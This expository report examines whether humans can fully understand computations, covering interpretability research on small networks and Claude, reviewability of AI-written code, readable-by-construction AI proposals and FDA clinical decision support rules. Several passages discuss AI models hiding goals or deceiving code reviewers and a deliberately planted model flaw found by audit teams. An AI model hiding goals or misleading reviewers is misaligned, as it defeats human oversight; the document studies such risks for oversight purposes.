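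A single value of k doesn't separate the answers well. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 20, the right answer, 7, and a wrong one, 15, score as follows if all five count equally (the real network weights them somewhat differently):

| Value of k | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
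| Answer 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

With k = 14 alone, the two answers almost tie, but over all five values the right one wins easily.

The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of these cosines explains 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 closely follow a formula with a single value of k, and replacing them with their formulas did not change the network's accuracy. Removing everything except the five key frequencies from the final scores slightly improved the network's performance.

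### Later accounts of the same task

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that this explanation described the middle layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other.

Other networks also seemed to add in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied similar networks and called the method above the "Clock". They described a second method, the "Pizza", which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that gives 4, the right sum. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza score includes a factor for this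 weakness:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first part is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three. Some networks used more complicated methods without circles.

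Yip and colleagues then explained the middle layer of the Pizza networks. Each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, and that area gives the right score.

In 2025 two papers by an overlapping group of researchers disputed that the Clock and the Pizza are separate methods. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow a loose version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and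 colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, found nearly identical structures in both, and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. It also reports that networks trained on multiplication seemed much harder to interpret only because researchers analysed them with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the right tool, the networks' method turned out to be simple too. An official's finding that nobody can understand a network may therefore reflect the methods available at the time.

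Experts have disagreed for almost three years about how a tiny network works, even though they can see every number in it. Nobody disputes what the network does, because a computer can quickly run it on all 12,769 pairs. An official who needed to know whether it adds correctly would have learned more from that test than from any of the explanations.

### Grading an explanation by its proof

The disagreement lasted partly because researchers had no common measure of how good an explanation is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof and a higher guaranteed accuracy.

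Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time. They give more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copy the number with the most weight.

The longest proof requires no understanding. It runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. A shorter proof uses the way the network combines its inputs. Take the list 3, 40, 17, 8. If the network answers 40 for every list that combines 40 and the final 8 with only one of the other two numbers, it must also answer 40 for this list. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs also rely on the finding that larger numbers get more weight. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

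| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how weight grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for tighter estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. After that, the guarantee falls quickly, although the networks are just as accurate. A proof has to assume that whatever it doesn't explain behaves as badly as possible. Small unexplained errors in several parts of a network may cancel out in practice, but a proof that can't show this has to assume they add up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. If so, people could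 understand a network's main mechanism very well and still be unable to prove much about the network.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this method can grade explanations regardless of how they were produced. Two assessors who ran the same proof would also get the same guarantee. But the result is a number such as 95.3 percent, and a regulator would still have to decide how high that number must be to count as full understanding. The method also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, as formal verification does.

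### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is the group with the strict standard. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection released in January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that carry out simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Fully understood by ARC |
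|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

With only two numbers, x and y, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network by hand that calculates y − x and picks x if the result is positive. The trained network does almost the same thing, but first multiplies x and y by slightly different amounts. Where the two numbers are close, these amounts differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when x and y are nearly equal. From this, ARC calculated an expected error rate of one in about 2π × 2,048, or 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

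ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy derived from its structure instead of from trial runs. The simpler of ARC's two ways of scoring explanations compares this estimate with random testing to see which comes closer to the true accuracy for the same amount of computing. For the smallest network, the explanation does much better, because a few calculations estimate accuracy as well as tens of thousands of tests.

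The other method, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. One bit is as surprising as guessing a coin toss correctly. For the smallest network, ARC had to check the signs of 10 parameters and the sizes of four (14 bits), make four comparisons (4 bits), and confirm two near-equalities to one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits that training used to select it, since training can account for that much coincidence. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

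Checking every case, as ARC did here, doesn't work for larger networks because the number of cases grows exponentially. In the 432-parameter network, ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest number with one item left out, which is a sensible way to look for the second-largest. But this explains only five of the 16 hidden neurons, and most of the other 11 have too many connections to untangle in the same way. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random testing does.

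The addition network is about 500 times larger, and researchers describe it as fully reverse-engineered. ARC's stricter standard explains part of the difference, but the addition task also has a regular mathematical structure that makes a large network easier to describe. Exempting networks below a certain size would therefore be a poor substitute for the understanding threshold. Random testing may also miss very rare failures, which ARC hopes better estimates based on structure will eventually catch.

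### Training networks to be easier to read

OpenAI has tried to train networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their parameters to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. A zero parameter removes a connection, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict text equally well.

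The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, spending about a day on each. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and a later part of the network copies the type to the end. The circuit still works with the rest of the network switched off, and the network fails at the task without the circuit.

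Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the result is high enough. With two open brackets, the average is 2/20, or 0.1, after 20 symbols, but only 0.01 after 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would close long lists incorrectly, and it did. They also caused errors by putting extra brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists even caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had traced. The researchers knew to test long lists because they understood the mechanism, and tests on short lists would have missed the fault.

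Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best systems. Even in these small models, large parts of the computation remain unexplained, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of such a network people can describe without choosing a task first. They switched off one parameter at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that parameter matters, such as near verbs of speech like "called" and "shouted". They then switched the parameter back on only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to restore at least 75 percent of the lost performance, while switching it on everywhere else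 could restore at most 25 percent. The rule also had to hold up on new text. These are the shares of non-zero parameters that passed reliably:

| Network | Parameters with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

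Sparse training helps, but even in the best case 85 percent of the non-zero parameters have no reliable description. The rules also describe only when a parameter matters, not what it contributes.

### Tracing single answers in Claude

Anthropic has applied interpretability to models in public use. Its *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps between a prompt and the model's response. To draw one, researchers first build a replacement model, in which parts that are easier to interpret imitate parts of the original.

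*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature (a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept) for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". The model therefore works through an intermediate step instead of just recalling a memorized answer. Anthropic also used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the same prompt in three languages activates similar circuits, as Willison reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

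Anthropic's study of that model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even a successful graph explains only one response to one prompt, so Creel's objection to following a single path also applies here. The graph may reflect the replacement model rather than the original, and Gao and colleagues note that the method doesn't fully explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on.

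Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, researchers had found about 3 percent at most. Full understanding is supposed to expose hidden goals, and one could easily lie among the features they hadn't found. Reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers also falls short of full understanding, and OpenAI calls relying on that reasoning alone brittle.

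### Which questions are hard for which models

The difficulty of explaining neural networks might only reflect how young the research is. Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux looked for more basic limits in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They compared three kinds of model: linear models, which add up points for each feature of a case; decision diagrams, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions; and multilayer neural networks. For each kind, they worked out how hard it is for a computer to answer four questions about a decision:

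| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular features settle the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

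"Easy" means some method stays reasonably fast as the model grows. "Hard" means no method does so in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Suppose a linear model approves a loan if 5A + 3B + 2C + D is at least 6, where each letter is 1 if the applicant has that feature and 0 if not. Someone with A, C and D scores 8 and gets the loan. Losing A would reduce the score to 3, so one change is enough to reverse the decision. A and C together guarantee the loan because they give 7 points, and no single feature is enough. For any linear model, a computer can find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision, and the fewest features that guarantee it, by sorting the features by their points.

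Sorting doesn't help with the last question. If we know only that an applicant has A, there are eight ways to fill in B, C and D, and seven of them lead to approval. Counting them is simple with three unknown features, but 100 unknown features have about 10³⁰ combinations, and nobody knows an exact method that is fast for every set of points.

These results give some support to rules that treat simple types of model more leniently, since all four questions are hard to answer for multilayer networks. They also support Lipton's view that linear models are not inherently understandable, because how easy a model is to explain depends on what someone wants to know. A lender who has to tell applicants why it refused them needs answers to the first three questions, while an auditor who wants to know how many kinds of applicant a model would approve needs an answer to the fourth.

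However, the results concern the hardest cases as models grow, so they provide little information about any particular model. ARC could explain its 10-parameter network completely, while no one could read a decision diagram with a million questions. A computer may also answer a question about a model quickly without helping a person understand the model.

### Whether full understanding is possible or necessary

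Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI, including deception, come from people's inability to see inside it. He expects interpretability to become "a true 'MRI for AI'" within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. He also worries that AI is advancing so fast that these tools may come too late.

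Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott take the opposite view in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can reduce such a large and complex system to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and would rather study models at a higher level than their individual parts. Gao and colleagues, who work on detailed explanations, share part of this doubt. They accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

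ARC's long-term plan suggests that human understanding may also be unnecessary. ARC wants an algorithm that can estimate important facts about a network from its structure, such as how often the network will fail, even if no person can follow the reasoning. ARC calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. It would resemble a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people could trust before anyone had explained it.

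The evidence so far favours the sceptics of full understanding. Researchers have explained only a small share of even the models built to be readable, and frontier models are far larger. AI could change this by doing much of the explaining, as it did when it wrote the rules for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim. But if an AI system produced a correct catalogue of a billion features, no person could read it all, and it would be doubtful whether "a human could fully understand" the model.

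Amodei's goal is less demanding than full understanding. He wants a scan that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, and he expects developers to use it alongside other methods, as doctors do with an MRI. In 2025 he thought it was too early for governments to require such scans, and suggested that companies instead disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

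## Readable code written by AI

Nobody fully understands a large language model, but most programmers can read the programs it writes. The understanding threshold would therefore keep the model under oversight and exempt much of its output, because a computation qualifies if a human could understand it, whether or not anyone does. When people wrote all software, the author of a readable program usually understood it, but an AI may write a readable program that nobody has understood.

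### How much code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code by April 2026, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026), up from 25 percent in October 2024 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Nobody has measured the share across the industry, but in a survey by the company Sonar, 1,149 software professionals estimated that AI had written or substantially assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025.

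People may not direct the work either. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Google and Anthropic both have people review AI-written code, but reviewers now have much more code to read. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines do not mean better software, but reviewers still have to read those lines. If reviewing one engineer's code took an hour a day in 2024, reviewing it with the same care would now take eight. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer who shipped 27 changes in one day, all written by Claude. In an eight-hour day, that is less than 18 minutes per change, including the time spent asking Claude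 for it.

Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and other companies have the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. People at these firms evidently still read at least some of the code.

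*When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files from three AI agents and graded each construct by the skill a reader needs. More than 90 percent of the constructs were basic and less than 1 percent required mastery, a profile similar to that of human code. However, the grades reflect which language features a program uses, not how hard its logic is to follow. Antihydra, for example, is hard to understand even though every entry in its table is basic.

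### How well people understand it

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tests whether AI help leaves programmers less able to check code. Its 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Half got a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

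The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on the questions about errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Screen recordings showed that people in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways:

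| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

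These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the scores. But the first and last groups both submitted AI-written code, and an official who saw only the finished programs could not have told which programmers had learned how the code worked.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 computer science students on code they had just submitted for a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their code, such as what a certain piece was for. Those who let the agent's changes through automatically got about 62 percent of these questions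 right. Those who approved changes file by file got about 78 percent, but they had also known more about web programming to begin with. Both scored below the chatbot group's average.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared code that people had written themselves, code they had produced with AI and code they had never seen. Their 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with a chatbot. For a third task they read only the description. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each program, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus, and asked the participants to find them:

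| Program | Errors found | Share of marks that were false alarms | Time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2.4% | 37 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 3.4% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 109 seconds |

An outside inspector is in the same position as the participants in the last row. Their score of two thirds is close to what Panko's students achieved when they inspected a spreadsheet alone. Memory partly explains the higher scores in the first row. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59 percent of the errors they found there, compared with 34 percent for the code written with AI.

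In this experiment, participants could have regained the missing understanding quickly. The chatbot saved them about ten minutes of programming on average, and searching the resulting code took only half a minute longer. But they did not spend the saved time on checking. They ran about as many tests as they did on their own code, and ten of them admitted they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One described his method as "tests pass, zap, done". Each program was a single short procedure, so understanding could well be harder to regain in larger systems.

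Companies can also have AI read the code. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can struggle to understand code too. Better AI reviewers would make the software safer, but they would not give any person the understanding that the threshold requires. It is also debatable whether Claude's review of code that Claude wrote counts as a check by anyone other than the maker.

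If the threshold required someone to actually understand the code, the error-finding task could be used to test that. An examiner would plant a few errors in a copy of the program and see whether the person responsible for it finds them. This would be a form of oversight, like the ten-timesheet test.

### Writing an AI system as ordinary code

Some alignment researchers want to use AI to write readable programs that replace opaque systems. If this worked, it would produce a computation that is both capable and understood, which is the test case the threshold currently lacks.

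The most direct proposal, constructability, would have language models write an AI system as ordinary code instead of training it. Each new ability would be submitted as a pull request, a proposed change that people and other AI systems review before it becomes part of the program. The reviewers would check the whole codebase before the system ran and remove any dangerous abilities. The proposers prefer many narrow systems that work together to a single general one.

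The best precedent offered for readable AI-written code is the chess engine Stockfish, which already played far better than any human before it adopted a neural network in 2020. Over the years it gained more than 700 points on the Elo scale, enough to score about 98 percent against its older version, while its code stayed about the same length. So people can write and read a program that outperforms them at a narrow task, though they still could not predict Stockfish's moves without running it.

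The proposers' prototype is much more modest. It recognizes one kind of flower by detecting petals and a central disk, and is right 76 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for an ordinary trained network and 50 percent for guessing. It is not yet plain code, because it uses small neural networks to find the petals and disks.

The main open question, as the proposers acknowledge, is whether plain code can match neural networks at tasks such as Go or language. They argue that the code need not be impossibly long. Someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts, which would take 100 million lines of code at ten lines each. But one person reading a line every five seconds during ordinary working hours would need about 69 years to read that much. The proposers expect AI to help with the review, so people would understand parts of the program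 and rely on AI for the rest.

### Cognitive emulation

The AI safety company Conjecture asks for a less complete understanding. Its 2023 *Cognitive Emulation* proposes systems that reason in ways people would recognize and are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Some parts could still be neural networks. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and wants developers to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it is. Developers would have to understand the system well enough to be sure that its abilities stay within a roughly human range.

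Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* says the company is building such systems. But when it announced the plan, the company withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build AI as powerful as possible. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* objects that outsiders would have to take the system's safety properties at face value, much as they do with today's opaque models. Conjecture's secrecy may be prudent, but a regulator can't exempt a system based on an understanding that only its makers have.

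### Turning trained networks into programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using neural networks for learning and then replacing them with ordinary code. They argue that networks succeed because training can improve them in many small steps, whereas searching through all possible programs would take far too long. Once a network has found a good method, code could carry it out just as efficiently. Other AI systems would extract the method as code and prove that the code meets a specification.

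People would have to understand the specification, which they would write with AI's help, and trust a proof checker that no AI was allowed to write. (Tegmark and Omohundro mention one that is only 300 lines long.) Nobody would have to read the extracted code, so it could be safe without meeting the threshold, like other verified software.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a small version of the extraction step. They trained networks that update a memory as they read a list one item at a time, then automatically converted the networks into Python. This worked for 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to work out each program from examples, solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 of the 32 that the conversion solved.

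One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its memory always settled into one of four patterns, which the method interpreted as two yes-or-no values: the digit to write and the digit to carry. The extracted program adds up each column, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, it works from the right:

| Column | Digits | Carried in | Total | Written | Carried out |
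|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 100, which is binary for 4. This is the column addition that children learn at school. The researchers then proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

The method failed on other tasks, such as finding the largest number so far. One cause was that some networks store quantities that vary smoothly rather than forming separate patterns. Even when the method succeeded, the resulting program could be hard to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, one extracted program began with the unexplained values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and combined them in five interlocking formulas. When the researchers simplified the network first, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them up. Both programs are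 short, explicit Python, but only the second is easy to understand.

### When the author cannot be trusted

Readable code from an untrusted author can still mislead reviewers, and two proposals add checks to guard against this. The constructability proposal calls for isolating the AI that writes the code, holding it to normal engineering standards, and testing the result extensively, including in simulations, before using it. As a working hypothesis, it sets aside the most serious kind of deception, suggesting that people probably overestimate it. That is a large assumption for a safety plan. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof checker is a stronger safeguard because it does not depend on trusting the author, although the specification can still have gaps.

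### From understood parts to an understood whole

Constructability and cognitive emulation both assemble large systems from parts that people can follow, in the hope that people will then understand the whole. A case from Amazon's website shows how this can fail with only two parts. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. He followed the prices for several days and, without seeing either seller's program, worked out how each set its price from the other's:

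first price = 0.9983 × second price

second price = 1.270589 × first price

The first rule keeps its seller's price slightly below the competition's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not have the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more than the first seller to make a profit. Each rule is sensible and does what its owner wanted.

Together, they multiply the second price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, in every round. Suppose that it starts at $50:

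| Rounds | Second seller's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $50 |
| 10 | $539 |
| 20 | $5,812 |
| 30 | about $63,000 |
| 40 | about $675,000 |
| 42 | about $1.09 million |

The sellers updated their prices about once a day, so the price could pass a million dollars in six weeks. The actual price reached $23.7 million before somebody intervened.

Prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and sink towards zero if it is below 1. With the first seller's rule fixed, any markup above about 0.17 percent would have sent prices up forever. But the product appears in neither program, so a person could understand either one perfectly and not know that prices would keep rising.

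Unlike these sellers, the designer of a single system can see all the parts. But 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. The parts in most of these combinations may never interact, but someone has to find out which ones do. Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving that the parts are safe in combination as well as separately. In the sellers' case, that would have required someone to think of specifying a maximum price.

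A simple limit on one program can do more to keep a combined system safe than a full understanding of both programs. If the first seller's program had been capped at $200, the second seller's price could never have gone above about $254. Conjecture's plan to keep a system's abilities within known bounds is appealing for a similar reason. So is its hope that such systems will fail in human ways, since a person setting prices by hand would hardly have asked a million dollars for a textbook. But one reader of *Cognitive Emulation* doubted that familiar parts are enough, because companies are made of humans and people don't know how to build companies that behave safely either.

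## Medical software that a clinician can review

American law already contains a rule much like the understanding threshold. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software for doctors and nurses from the legal definition of a medical device, provided that they can review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and often must clear or approve them before they can be sold. Excluded software doesn't need this permission, so the user's review takes the place of the FDA's.

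### Four criteria

Congress added the exemption in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. It covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians prevent, diagnose or treat disease. A software function (one thing that a program does) has to meet all four criteria. The examples below come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January 2026:

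| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images, or signals from the body or from laboratory instruments | Uses a glucose result from a laboratory report | Analyses the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. Works with medical information, such as test results and practice guidelines | Matches a diagnosis to treatment guidelines | Uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
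| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Ranks arthritis treatments for a doctor | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient fits the guidelines | Raises an alarm for a possible stroke |

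Even if software meets all four criteria, the health secretary can bring it back under regulation when it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The insulin calculator shows that simple software does not automatically qualify for exemption. A patient might take one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate in a meal, plus one for every 50 points of blood glucose above 100. For a 60-gram meal and a reading of 200, the dose is 6 + 2, or 8 units. This is hardly more difficult than the payroll formula, and adding exercise would not make it much harder. The calculator remains a device because its user is a patient and the decision is urgent.

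### What the clinician has to be able to review

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should identify the inputs and explain how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data need to be. They should also describe the method in plain language, including the general approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. With each recommendation, the software should show relevant patient information and flag anything missing or unexpected in the input. Developers may use other means, as long as a professional can still independently review the basis for the recommendations.

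Clinicians don't have to be able to retrace every calculation, which simulatability would require. In Creel's terms, they get a summary of the algorithm and some facts about the current run, but they may learn nothing about the code. Software that uses machine learning can therefore meet the criterion, and the FDA lists machine learning among the approaches a developer might summarize. At a town hall in March 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras said that even software built on a large language model may meet the criterion.

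*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, disputes this. It argues that a language model's explanation is just more output, not the reasoning that led to the recommendation. The model may also cite a real study that does not support its claim, which a clinician can discover only by checking each source. This is a serious problem when the clinician has only the explanation, but it matters less when the clinician can check the recommendation without it. A doctor who finds in the guideline that the drug is recommended for patients like this one has a good reason to prescribe it, however the model arrived at its recommendation.

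Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however simple it is, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because no alert appeared. In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still regulate the same program if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, although a doctor could understand both versions equally well. Deoras added that not every warning about the next 24 hours fails, so developers can't treat that period as a fixed limit.

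### Two programs that could share the same code

Two of the FDA's examples work in nearly the same way. One ranks cancer drugs for a doctor and the other ranks treatments for depression. Both search a database of clinical studies for results in patients with a similar diagnosis and background. The cancer program passes the fourth criterion, and the depression program fails it:

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
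|---|---|---|
| Identifies the patient data it uses | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves time for review | Yes | Yes |
| Provides the full study reports | Yes | No |
| Points out the studies closest to the patient's case | Yes | No |
| Shows warnings from the drug labels | Yes | No |

The developer of the depression program could fix all three failures without changing how it ranks treatments. The fourth criterion therefore depends on what accompanies a computation, so one program can meet it while another with identical code fails. A careful psychiatrist could use the accompanying reports to discover that the program had given a weak study too much weight, but the reports don't improve the ranking itself.

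A third example is software that uses machine learning to recommend follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it fails the review criterion because clinicians can't tell which parts of the patient's record it uses, whether the developer validated it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A developer could supply all of this information for many trained models, so using machine learning doesn't by itself disqualify software.

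### What changed from 2022, and who objected

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes how the FDA now applies the same statute more leniently than in its 2022 guidance. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. The agency still holds that software with a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It can withdraw this policy.

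The FDA also expects less detailed disclosure. Developers may now put the most relevant information first and keep the rest available on request, to avoid overloading clinicians. Gonzalez and Newberger think companies with complex or proprietary algorithms will welcome this.

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute and so held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The exclusion of urgent decisions is still controversial. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single source from 2004.

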